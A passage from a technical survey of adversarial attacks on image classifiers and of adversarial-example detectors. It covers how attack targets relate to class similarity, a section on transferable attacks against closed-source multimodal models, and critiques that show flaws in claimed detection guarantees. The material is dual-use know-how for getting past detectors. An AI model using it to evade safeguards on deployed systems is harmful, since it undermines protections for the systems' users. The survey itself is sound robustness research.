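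The disagreement is about whether the detector should catch wrong labels or tampering. Capsule reconstruction can only catch wrong labels. It compares the picture with its label, so it cannot recognise a 6 that has been altered into a convincing 0. Catching that would require evidence of the alteration, such as unusual noise or a copy of the original.

On CIFAR-10, the altered picture apparently often looked like neither class. Under both views, a detector makes a mistake when it accepts such a picture, for example by accepting a blurred mixture of cat and dog as a dog.

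How researchers count errors matters most for similar classes, because a small change can turn an image of one class into an image of the other. Suppose 60% of altered shirts pass as T-shirts, and people would now call half of those T-shirts. The undetected rate is 60% if all of them count as errors and 30% if only the mislabeled ones do. Hardly any bags altered to pass as pullovers would look like pullovers to people, so the two rates would be nearly the same. Some of the detectors' apparent weakness on similar pairs could therefore come from how researchers count errors.

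### Where attacks land on ImageNet

ImageNet has many more similar classes than Fashion-MNIST. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which wrong labels a network gives to pictures altered to fool a different network. They used PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, seven networks, and 19,025 pictures that all seven classified correctly. This produced 289,244 cases in which an altered picture also fooled a second network.

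In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was among the five most likely classes for the unaltered picture. One of those five is the correct class, so most of the errors went to just four of the 999 wrong classes for each picture. The wrong label also tended to be in the same broad group as the correct one, as the table shows. The last column is the share expected if the wrong label were random.

| Source group | Classes in group | Errors that stayed in the group | Random wrong label |
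|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The attacks targeted particular classes on the first network, but the study counted any wrong label the second network gave. The results therefore show which wrong labels pictures receive when the attacker has little control over the outcome. They do not show that an attacker with full access to the classifier would struggle to reach a distant class.

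They give some support to the idea that untargeted attacks often end in a similar class, which would make Wu and colleagues' high ImageNet scores more encouraging. But Wu and colleagues' attacks used the network they were meant to fool, so they may have ended in different classes from the attacks in Ozbulak and colleagues' study.

Ozbulak and colleagues also question what should count as a successful attack. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should be treated as seriously as misreading a road sign, and suggest that many of these errors are plausible misclassifications.

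### Choosing the nearest or farthest target

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) compared attacks aimed at similar and dissimilar classes. For each ImageNet class, they looked up the most similar and least similar classes. One measure of similarity came from CLIP's vectors for the class names, and another from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings. They then ran five targeted attacks against three networks.

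With target classes chosen using CLIP, attacks produced the target label in 55.3% of attempts for the most similar class and 39.2% for the least similar. With WordNet, the rates were 55.6% and 43.8%. Two language models trained only on text gave smaller gaps, of about 6 and 7 percentage points.

These averages combine attacks with very different rates. The table gives the rates for CLIP's choices, averaged over the three networks. The momentum method is a variant of BIM, and SPSA estimates the direction of change by trying random changes.

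| Attack | Most similar target | Least similar target |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | 0.3% |
| SPSA | 26% | 0.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 34% | 4% |
| Momentum method | 98% | 92% |
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The three weaker attacks had a real chance only when aimed at a similar class, but similarity made no difference for PGD. The low rates for Carlini–Wagner are surprising, because this attack nearly always got its target label against Qin and colleagues' capsule network. The version used here was probably much weaker, so the low rates may reflect the limited effort put into the attack more than what it can achieve.

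Filus and Cruz-Duarte also measured similarity only from class names, which can differ from how similar the classes look to a network. They did not include a detector, so we can't tell from their results whether attacks aimed at similar classes are harder to detect when PGD succeeds against both similar and dissimilar classes.

### The extra cost of choosing a target

Even when nearly every attack succeeds, the attacker may have to change some pictures more than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured these changes in three image collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and computer-generated pictures in 10 classes, one for each image generator. They resized the pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels on each side, trained separate networks for each size, and attacked the most robust network they found.

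The table compares the targeted and untargeted versions of each attack by the mean squared error (the average squared change to a pixel value) needed to succeed on 90% of pictures. It shows how many times larger this error was for the targeted version, first as an average over all target classes and then for the hardest target class.

| Dataset | Average, 64 pixels | Average, 400 pixels | Hardest, 64 pixels | Hardest, 400 pixels |
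|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 3.82 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 3.15 |
| Food | 3.56 | 2.63 | 5.46 | 4.41 |
| Image generators | 3.46 | 3.90 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

These errors are squared, so the ratios in ordinary ℓ2 distance are smaller. A ratio of 2.25 means the targeted attack moved the picture 1.5 times as far, and a ratio of 3.90 means about twice as far.

The ratio fell as resolution increased for seeds and food, but not for image generators. The absolute gap shrank in all three collections, by a factor of about 35 for seeds, 9 for food and 18 for image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think numerical error may explain why the ratio didn't fall for image generators, since the changes to the generated pictures were extremely small at the highest resolution.

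An untargeted attack usually ends in whichever class is easiest to reach, which is often a similar one. The ratio therefore roughly compares an average target with the easiest one, and a falling ratio suggests that the gap between them is shrinking. The researchers also examined every pair of source and target classes and found none for which an attack was impractical. But they published results only for averages and the hardest targets, so we can't check how closely the difficulty of an attack followed the similarity between classes.

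They also prove a theorem that points in the same direction. Let n be the number of pixel values, γ the mean squared error allowed to an untargeted attacker, and V₀ the smallest share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any class. Under the theorem's assumptions, a targeted attack succeeds with high probability if its allowance is just over

γ(1 + √(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))².

As n grows, the term under the square root shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches γ. This limit is the same for every pair of classes, so in very high dimensions a distant target would be almost as easy to reach as a similar one.

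However, the theorem assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. The same paper's measurements show that real classes are concentrated in tiny regions. At typical perturbation sizes, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success then falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that the cost shrinks therefore comes from the experiments.

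### Attacks on multimodal models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in 12 multimodal models, which take pictures as input and answer in text. In each attack, they tried to make the model describe a source picture as if it were a particular target picture. They used CLIP to measure how similar the two clean pictures were, and compared that similarity between successful and failed attacks.

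Successful attacks had a slightly higher average similarity than failed ones on all 12 models. The averages were 0.475 and 0.466 on the six commercial models, and 0.474 and 0.466 on the six open models. Jia and colleagues describe this association but do not conclude that similarity caused the success.

Part of the difference may come from how success was defined. A language model compared a description of the altered picture with one of the target picture, and the attack counted as successful if the two descriptions were similar enough. If the source and target pictures already show related things, even an accurate description of the source could score fairly well.

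### From easier attacks to harder detection

These studies show that weak attacks, attacks on the capsule network, and attacks that must transfer to another network reach similar classes more easily than dissimilar ones. A strong attack with full access to an ordinary classifier can usually reach any class within its budget, but it may need a larger change for some targets than for others. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to similarity.

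There is much less evidence on detection. Qin and colleagues measured undetected rates, but only averaged over random targets. The other studies of similarity and how hard a target is to reach did not use detectors. None of these studies compares undetected rates for similar and dissimilar pairs, so the claim that attacks aimed at similar classes are harder to detect remains an inference from how easy those classes are to reach.

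The inference is plausible for two reasons. Changing the label from "cat" to "dog" may use less of the perturbation budget than changing it to "truck", which would leave the attacker more of the budget for evading the detector. And a detector that compares the picture with its label has a smaller mismatch to find when the classes are similar. Both reasons apply to capsule reconstruction.

But the inference could fail for a detector that looks for traces of the attack itself. An attack aimed at a similar class might leave the same traces as one aimed at a distant class, particularly if both make the largest change allowed. The inference could also fail for strong attacks that move a picture's representation into the middle of the target class, where the similarity between the original and target classes no longer matters.

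## Can detection be guaranteed when classes are far enough apart?

It can, provided that an attack can move the representation only a limited distance. Suppose a detector accepts a picture labelled "dog" only if its representation is within a radius r of the dog prototype (the mean representation of the training dogs). Let D be the distance between the cat and dog prototypes, and let m be the farthest that an attack can move a representation. A cat picture that starts within r of the cat prototype will then be at least D − r − m from the dog prototype after the attack, so the detector must catch it if

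D > 2r + m.

If r is 1 and D is 5, the guarantee covers every attack that moves the representation by less than 3. A movement between 1.5 and 3 may bring the picture closer to the dog prototype and change its label, but the detector will flag it. Detection therefore tolerates twice as much movement as correct classification. A factor of two also connects the two problems in a much more general theorem. For similar classes, D may be smaller than 2r, in which case the guarantee covers no attacks.

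It is hard to find a small enough m. The perturbation budget limits how much the pixels change, but a network can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the representation. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked, a budget of 8/255 was enough to move pictures from one tight cluster to near another. Three recent papers claim guarantees based on something other than this simple distance argument.

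### Two ways of finding the nearest class

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, start from the idea that an attack with a limited movement can either spread it thinly over many activations or concentrate it in a few. They expected that two measures of distance, each sensitive to one of these patterns, would be hard to fool together. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take the representation just before the network's final layer and normalise it, so that its coordinates are positive and add up to 1. Call the result p.
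2. Normalise the prototype c of each class in the same way.
3. Find the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(c‖p) = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ).
4. Find the class with the smallest count L₀(c, p), which is the number of coordinates where |cᵢ − pᵢ| > τ·μ. Here μ is the average of |cᵢ − pᵢ| over all coordinates, and τ is 0.75 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.
5. If both methods choose the same class, output it. Otherwise, flag the picture.

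Suppose the cat prototype is (0.40, 0.10, 0.25, 0.25) and the dog prototype is (0.10, 0.40, 0.25, 0.25). The table shows a clean cat picture and two altered ones.

| Picture | Representation | KL to cat / dog | Count for cat / dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | (0.43, 0.09, 0.24, 0.24) | 0.002 / 0.471 | 1 / 2 | accepted as cat |
| First altered cat | (0.15, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.277 / 0.023 | 2 / 4 | flagged |
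| Second altered cat | (0.09, 0.43, 0.24, 0.24) | 0.471 / 0.002 | 2 / 1 | accepted as dog |

The first altered cat is much closer to the dog prototype, but the count still favours "cat". It differs from the dog prototype by 0.05 in every coordinate, so all four differences exceed three-quarters of their average. The count depends on how evenly the differences are spread, not on their overall size, so multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged.

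This makes the count an odd measure of distance, and an ordinary network is not suited to it. Before fine-tuning, the detector accepted only 5.26% of clean pictures with the right label. Li and Shoukry therefore fine-tuned the network on clean pictures to make both measures small for the correct class and large for the others. Fine-tuning raised the figure to 74.48%, although other tables in the paper give 85.0% and 94.8% for networks fine-tuned with the same two measures.

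The second altered cat passes because its representation at this layer lies among those of real dogs. No detector that uses only this layer could do better there. A guarantee of detection therefore requires assuming that such attacks don't occur.

### The theorem

Let p* be the clean representation and p̂ = p* + δ the attacked one. Let c* be the prototype of the source class and ĉ the prototype of the target class. Li and Shoukry make four assumptions:

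- A1: All representations and prototypes have positive coordinates that add up to 1.
- A2: The attack moves the representation by at most a fixed distance, ‖δ‖ ≤ m. (The paper calls this limit ε, but it is different from the perturbation budget for the pixels.)
- A3: The attack changes no coordinate by more than 3/16 of its original value, |δᵢ| ≤ (3/16)p*ᵢ.
- A4: On the clean picture, both methods choose the true class.

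Under the theorem, if there is at least one coordinate i where

|c*ᵢ − ĉᵢ| > Γᵢ,

then no attack that meets these assumptions can make both methods choose the target class. Class similarity enters through the gap on the left, which tends to be small when two prototypes are alike. But one large gap is enough, so two classes that differ in a single activation could qualify.

The threshold Γᵢ depends on m, the clean representation, both prototypes and the total change the attack makes, so it can't be calculated from the prototypes alone. An operator also couldn't check the condition for an incoming picture, because that requires knowing the picture's true class and its representation before any attack.

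A3 is a strong assumption. Both altered cats in the example violate it, since a fall from 0.43 to 0.15 is a change of 65%. Li and Shoukry call the assumption mild, arguing that larger changes are rarely effective or imperceptible. But they plot an attack on cosine similarity in which a few coordinates change by more than 75%. It is unclear whether the plot measures change the same way A3 does.

### Does the proof work?

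The proof has three main steps. The first is to derive a condition that any attack must meet to change the KL prediction. The second is to show that changing the count prediction requires moving some coordinates by at least a minimum amount. The third is to argue that moving them this far uses up so much of the allowed movement that the attack can no longer meet the KL condition.

The first step contains an error. Let ΔKL be the clean picture's margin, KL(ĉ‖p*) − KL(c*‖p*). An attack changes the KL prediction from the source class to the target class only if

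Σ (ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ) log(1 + δᵢ/p*ᵢ) ≥ ΔKL.

This is exact. Li and Shoukry then expand the logarithm and drop every term after the first, δᵢ/p*ᵢ, because the dropped terms add up to something negative in each coordinate. They conclude that the attack must satisfy

Σ (ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ) δᵢ/p*ᵢ > ΔKL.

But each dropped term is multiplied by ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ. The entries of each prototype add up to 1, so these differences add up to zero, and some must be negative. In those coordinates the dropped terms become positive, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

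A small example shows that the conclusion can be false. Let the source prototype be (0.75, 0.25), the target prototype (0.90, 0.10) and the clean representation (0.80, 0.20). The margin is 0.0293. An attack that moves the representation to (0.83, 0.17) changes the KL prediction from source to target, since the divergence is now 0.0204 for the source class and 0.0198 for the target class. The sum in the paper's condition is 0.0281, which is below the margin. The counts always tie with two coordinates, so this example does not strictly meet A4, but similar examples with four coordinates meet all the assumptions.

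This error is fairly easy to fix. Under A3, the dropped terms can add at most about 0.02 to the sum, so a slightly weaker condition still holds. The later steps would have to allow for the difference.

The last part of the proof is harder to repair. Li and Shoukry show that if a suitable τ exists, the gap between the prototypes exceeds Γᵢ. The theorem needs the converse, that a large enough gap ensures a suitable τ exists. The argument also considers only attacks that change the count at the coordinate with the large gap, but an attacker could leave that coordinate alone and change the count at another.

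That is enough to make the theorem false as stated. The following example has four coordinates and uses τ = 0.75.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat prototype | 0.250 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.350 |
| Dog prototype | 0.150 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| Clean cat | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Altered cat | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.247 |

For the clean picture, the KL divergence is 0.0294 for cat and 0.0311 for dog, and the counts are 2 and 3, so both methods choose "cat". For the altered picture, the divergences are 0.0310 and 0.0308 and the counts are 3 and 2, so both choose "dog" and the detector accepts the wrong label.

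The attack meets every assumption. It changes no coordinate by more than 1.2% and moves the representation by 0.0042. If m is 0.0043, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.0036 for the first coordinate, and the gap there is 0.1, more than 25 times as large. But this gap doesn't help, because the attack changes the counts at the second coordinate, where both were already close to changing.

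Pictures this close to both boundaries may be rare, but nothing in the theorem excludes them.

### What can still be guaranteed

A3 does give a simpler guarantee. If no coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its value, an attack can reduce the KL margin by at most 0.19·Σ|ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ|. If a picture's margin is larger than this for every wrong class, an attack can't make its KL prediction wrong, so the detector can't accept it with a wrong label. The clean cat in the first example has a margin of 0.469, and an attack could reduce it by at most 0.114.

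For a picture exactly at its own prototype, this guarantee holds whenever that prototype is more than 0.38 away from every other class's prototype. The distance is Σ|ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ|, which ranges from 0 to 2. If another prototype is closer, the margin may be too small to guarantee detection.

However, the guarantee depends mostly on A3 and not at all on the count. It is a guarantee of correct classification rather than detection, because the attack never changes the KL prediction. It would also require a proof that a given pixel budget ensures that A3 holds, which Li and Shoukry don't provide.

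### The test on 5,000 pictures

Li and Shoukry divided 5,000 test pictures from each of two datasets according to whether they met the theorem's conditions. They used a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10 and CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, where CLIP's text vectors for the classes served as prototypes. They generated the attacks with PGD. In the table, "clean errors" is the share of clean pictures that the detector flagged or accepted with a wrong label.

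| Dataset | Budget | Pictures that met the conditions | Recall | Other pictures | Recall | Clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3,345 | 100% | 1,655 | 42% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 2,967 | 100% | 2,033 | 45% | 13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2/255 | 510 | 100% | 4,490 | 84% | 49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | 556 | 100% | 4,444 | 80% | 50% |

There were no clean errors among the pictures that met the conditions, partly because A4 requires both methods to be right on the clean picture. The other group had all the clean errors, 260 on CIFAR-10 and 2,206 on Tiny-ImageNet at both budgets. An operator can't tell which pictures meet the conditions, so the relevant error rates are those for the whole test set, 5.2% on CIFAR-10 and 44.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

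The perfect recall is more impressive, because with no misses in 3,345 attempts, the true miss rate for this attack on such pictures is probably below 0.1%. But testing one attack can't confirm the theorem, which covers every possible attack. Li and Shoukry also don't say whether PGD was targeted, or whether it was adaptive and tried to fool both predictions at once. An attack on only one prediction could easily leave the other unchanged and trigger the alarm, even where a better attack would have succeeded.

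Li and Shoukry also define recall in an unusual way, counting an attacked picture as a true positive if the detector flags it or if it still gets the correct label. Many of the true positives may therefore be attacks that failed to change the label. In a separate CIFAR-10 test at 2/255, they counted only alarms, and only for pictures that the detector had accepted as clean before the attack. The detector flagged 64.3% of these after the attack, compared with an overall recall of 81% in the main test. This comparison is rough because the two networks had different clean accuracies.

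The threshold varies from picture to picture, so the two groups don't correspond to "dissimilar classes" and "similar classes". Two pictures of cats attacked towards the same class can fall in different groups. The paper doesn't break down its results by pair of classes. Tiny-ImageNet has many more similar classes than CIFAR-10, and far fewer of its pictures met the conditions, but the network and the type of prototype also differed. Li and Shoukry suggest that CLIP's enormous training set leaves the classes of a small, specialised task close together in its representation space.

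Detection may still be good when the conditions are not met. They were meant to be sufficient, so an attack that fails them may still cause a disagreement. At the smaller budget, recall on attacks that failed the conditions was twice as high on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

One possible reason is that the attack scrambled CLIP's representations so badly that the two predictions were nearly random. Two random guesses agree 1 time in 10 with ten classes, but 1 time in 200 with Tiny-ImageNet's 200. Li and Shoukry give this explanation for a related result, the rise in Tiny-ImageNet recall to 94% when they added cosine similarity as a third measure. They warn that such a detector raises alarms because the classifier has broken down. The 97% recall on CIFAR-10 in the paper's abstract comes from another variant, KoALA+, which adds coordinates to push the prototypes apart.

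### One plane for each attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, claim a different kind of separation, between clean and adversarial pictures in general. Their detector computes 51 numbers from the pixels, without using the classifier under attack: 9 describe the picture's spatial frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients, 2 its edges and texture, and 1 its distance from a reference set of normal pictures. A separate small classifier then uses these numbers to label the picture clean or adversarial.

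The detector did well on standard attacks. Its best version uses boosted decision trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested this version on the same attack, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, it classified 99.5% to 99.85% of the pictures correctly. When they trained on one attack and tested on another, the accuracy of the different versions ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%.

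The paper has two theorems. Let φ(x) be the list of 51 numbers for a clean picture x, and φ(x') the list for its altered version. The first theorem is

‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂²,

where δ₁ is the change in high-frequency energy and δ₂ is the change in the entropy of the gradients. This is true of any list that includes those two numbers, because the squared length of a vector is at least the sum of the squares of two of its components. It puts no lower limit on δ₁ or δ₂. If an attack leaves both unchanged, the theorem only guarantees that the distance is at least zero.

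By the second theorem, if the two lists are farther apart than the normal variation within a class, some flat plane separates them. Yang and colleagues construct it by setting

w = φ(x') − φ(x) and b = −wᵀφ(x) − ½‖w‖²,

and scoring any picture z by wᵀφ(z) + b. The clean picture scores −½‖w‖² and the altered one +½‖w‖². The plane lies halfway between them, and it exists for any two different points, however close together they are.

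A detector needs one boundary that works for all pictures. Suppose it assigns each picture a single number, and two clean pictures get 0 and 1. An attack moves the first to −2 and the second to 3. Each picture has moved by 2, more than the difference between the clean pictures, and each pair has a threshold that separates the altered picture from its original. But no single threshold puts both clean pictures on one side and both altered pictures on the other.

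The theorem therefore doesn't explain the high accuracy. The boosted trees also aren't limited to a single plane, so they could learn to flag values on both sides of the clean range.

Neither theorem involves the source or target class. FeatureLens doesn't use the label either, so class similarity could affect it only through the size of the alteration, as with Krakover and colleagues' CLIP detector.

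### Comparing neighbours in two spaces

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares a picture's neighbours in the network's ordinary representation space with its neighbours among pictures that have undergone a form of rounding called prime quantization. For each pixel value between 0 and 1, the method multiplies by 10ᵏ, drops the fraction, moves to the prime number just below or just above, and divides by 10ᵏ again. A secret string of bits determines which prime is used for each value. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. Changing the value to 0.385 makes no difference, because it also becomes 38.

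The idea is that an attack moves the picture in the first space, while the rounding absorbs much of the change in the second. The amount absorbed depends on k. With k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, but the smallest change to a pixel in an ordinary stored picture, 1/255, is about 39 on this scale, so every changed pixel moves into a different gap between primes. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks will cross such boundaries, but argue that the two sets of neighbours still diverge.

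The detector measures this with the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares two sets of points using only the distances within each set, so the sets can be in different spaces. The discrepancy is zero if the points can be paired up so that all the distances match. The detector calculates this and related measures for a picture's nearest neighbours and for a few reference points that summarise the whole dataset. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups, makes the final decision from six numbers.

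On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks, and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. On ImageNet, it was between 95.6% and 97.8% for six attacks. Against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the secret bits, accuracy was 84% to 90% on three datasets of small images.

The theorems are about nearest neighbours only. For a clean picture with K neighbours, the squared discrepancy is at most

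4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)²,

where U₁ and U₂ are limits on how far away the neighbours are in the two spaces. For an attacked picture, it is at least

2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D₂)²,

or zero if γ is smaller than D₂. This formula divides the attacked picture's neighbours in the network's space into a near group and a far group. The gap between the groups is γ, the share of neighbours in the far group is θ, and D₂ is the largest distance between any two neighbours in the prime space.

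A threshold can separate clean from attacked pictures if the second expression is larger than the first. With the detector's 8 neighbours divided equally, γ must exceed D₂ by more than 2.65 times U₁ + U₂. Kaul and colleagues report a gap of 3.567 in one experiment. But two small colour pictures whose values all differ by 0.1 are already 5.5 apart, and the rounding hardly changes this. Unless the researchers rescaled these distances, D₂ was probably larger than γ, which would make the lower limit zero.

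The main theorem states that the discrepancies of clean and attacked pictures differ by at least a margin, but it defines that margin as zero whenever the two limits overlap. In that case, the theorem shows only that the absolute difference is at least zero, which is always true.

Kaul and colleagues also claim that the margin grows with the number of pixels and the square of the perturbation budget. This relies on an assumption that only sets an upper limit on how far an attack moves the representation on average, so an attack that hardly moved it would satisfy the assumption too. Their own formula for γ contradicts the claim. It subtracts twice the movement from the gap between near and far neighbours of the clean picture, so the guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack gets stronger.

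The good test results must therefore have some other explanation. The theorems also cover only the nearest neighbours, which are one part of the detector. The detector's accuracy was roughly 65% to 83% with either the nearest neighbours or the reference points alone, and 97% to 98% with both.

Class similarity plays almost no role in these theorems. The formulas include a term that is 1 if the attack changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. A husky relabelled as a malamute gets the same value as a cat relabelled as a truck, so even a corrected version of the argument would not show how far apart two classes have to be for detection to be guaranteed.

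## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting an altered picture and labelling it correctly is smaller than it looks. If someone alters a picture of a cat until a classifier outputs "dog", a detector only has to flag the picture, while a robust classifier (one that keeps the right label under attack) has to output "cat". But anyone with a detector that works for every perturbation up to a budget ε can use it to build a classifier that gives the right label for every perturbation up to ε/2, and such a classifier can likewise be turned into such a detector. Both constructions can take too long to be practical, but neither needs extra training data.

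### Robust accuracy with detection

The theorems treat the classifier and detector as a single function f, which outputs either a label or ⊥, meaning "rejected". It succeeds on a natural input x with true class y if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or ⊥ for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Here d is the chosen measure of distance, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of natural inputs on which f succeeds. It fails on an input if it rejects the clean version or if it accepts and mislabels even one perturbed version. A detector that flags everything therefore scores zero, because it rejects every clean input. Rejecting a perturbed input never counts as a failure, however small the perturbation. Ordinary robust accuracy has no ⊥ option, so the classifier must assign the label y to every perturbed input within the budget.

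Few detection papers report this score, so Tramèr estimates it from the rates they do report. The score is at least 1 minus the sum of the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses, and the classifier's error rate on clean pictures. With rates of 5%, 10% and 6%, for example, it is at least 79%. The true figure may be higher because the sum can count the same picture twice. But the estimate assumes that the paper tested the strongest possible attacks, and a stronger attack would lower it.

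### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose f succeeds on a picture x at budget ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run f on x̂. If f accepts, output its label.
2. If f rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output the label f gives it.
3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. Let x' be whichever picture the search finds. By the triangle inequality,

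d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Since f succeeds on x at budget ε, it gives the label y to every picture it accepts within ε of x. So x' has the label y, and the new classifier is right. The new classifier can fail only on pictures where f fails, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

For example, suppose pictures are points on a line, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector accepts anything within 1 of either point and rejects the rest. An attacker who can move the cat by 8 can't reach the dog's region, which starts at 9. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. The only points the detector accepts in that range are accepted as "cat", so the classifier outputs "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5 instead, the search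 runs from 1 to 9. The detector accepts 1 as "cat" and 9 as "dog", so the classifier could return either label.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. Choosing the nearer codeword recovers the message after one flip but not after two, because two flips turn 000 into something like 011, which is nearer to 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Natural pictures correspond to the codewords, although nobody has a list of them.

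The proof deals with one picture at a time, so it also covers a single pair of classes. If the new classifier labels an attacked cat "dog", f either rejects the clean cat or accepts some perturbation of it as a dog. A detector that reliably stopped cat-to-dog attacks at 8/255 would therefore yield a classifier that reliably resisted them at 4/255. If no classifier, however slow, can reliably distinguish two classes under attacks at 4/255, no detector can reliably protect that pair at 8/255.

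### Building a detector from a classifier

In the other direction, suppose a classifier g gives the right label to every picture within ε/2 of x. The detector built from g accepts a picture only if g gives the same label to every picture within ε/2 of it.

To see why this works up to ε, suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by ε and the detector accepts the result as a dog. Then g must label everything within ε/2 of the altered picture "dog", including the picture halfway between it and the original. But the halfway picture is also within ε/2 of the original, so g must label it "cat", which is a contradiction. The argument needs a halfway point, which always exists under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not under every metric, although Tramèr states the theorem for any metric.

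This detector rejects clean pictures that are too close to a class boundary, and its accuracy on clean pictures is only as high as g's accuracy on attacked ones. In 2022 the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. A detector built from it would reject or mislabel about 21% of clean pictures.

The option to reject still helps. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) report in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that the best robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 67%. If the slow detector could run, it would reach at least 79% at the same budget. Detection is easier in this sense, but a detector can do no better than a classifier could at half the budget.

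### When two classes are closer than the budget

The definition of success limits how well a detector can do on similar classes. Let x be a natural husky and x' a natural malamute, with d(x, x') ≤ ε. To succeed on x', the detector must accept it as a malamute. But x' is also an allowed perturbation of x, so to succeed on x, the detector must label x' "husky" or reject it. It can't do both, so it fails on at least one of the two pictures.

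If many natural pictures form such pairs, any detector must fail often. Suppose a test set has 100 huskies and 100 malamutes, and 40 of the huskies each have a different malamute within the budget. Any detector fails at least once per pair, or at least 40 times in 200, so its robust accuracy with detection is at most 80%.

This limit applies to the pictures themselves, unlike the total variation limit, so adding a second model can't help. KoALA's gap condition is also different, because it compares prototypes inside one network.

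Tramèr gives an example from MNIST. Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 that missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, at a false positive rate of at most 20%. This implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%. But 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a 4 with a real 9.

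The reported rates are inconsistent at this budget. If the detector accepts about 79% of clean digits with the right label, it should do the same for about 79% of these replacements, assuming they are typical digits. Each accepted replacement counts as a failure on the original digit. Robust accuracy with detection should therefore be about 21% or less for digits that have such a replacement within the budget. The attack used in the reported test must have missed these replacements.

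The replacement really is a 9, so the detector is right to accept it under the error-region definition. Robust accuracy with detection uses the original label, so it makes sense only if the perturbation budget is too small to change what the picture shows.

### How far apart are classes in pixels?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between each picture and the nearest training picture of another class. The table gives the smallest distances. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes.

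| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training pictures | Smallest distance, test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26/255 | 188/255 | 207/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54/255 | 56/255 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 24/255 | 28/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3/255 | 46/255 | 57/255 |

The distance must exceed the budget for detection and twice the budget for correct classification. All four datasets easily meet both requirements after the researchers left out a handful of pictures. These included three Restricted ImageNet photographs that each appeared twice, once labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog". No detector can succeed on both copies, even without an attack.

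Yang and colleagues also proved that this separation makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. Suppose any two natural pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier outputs the class of the nearest natural picture. An attack that moves a picture of a cat by less than r leaves it less than r from the original picture and more than r from every natural picture of a dog, so the classifier still outputs "cat". However, building this classifier would require every possible natural picture, not only those in a training set.

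For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then, the known pictures of cats and dogs don't have to overlap. If a network gives altered cats the same representations as real dogs, the overlap comes from what the network has learned, and better training could in principle remove it.

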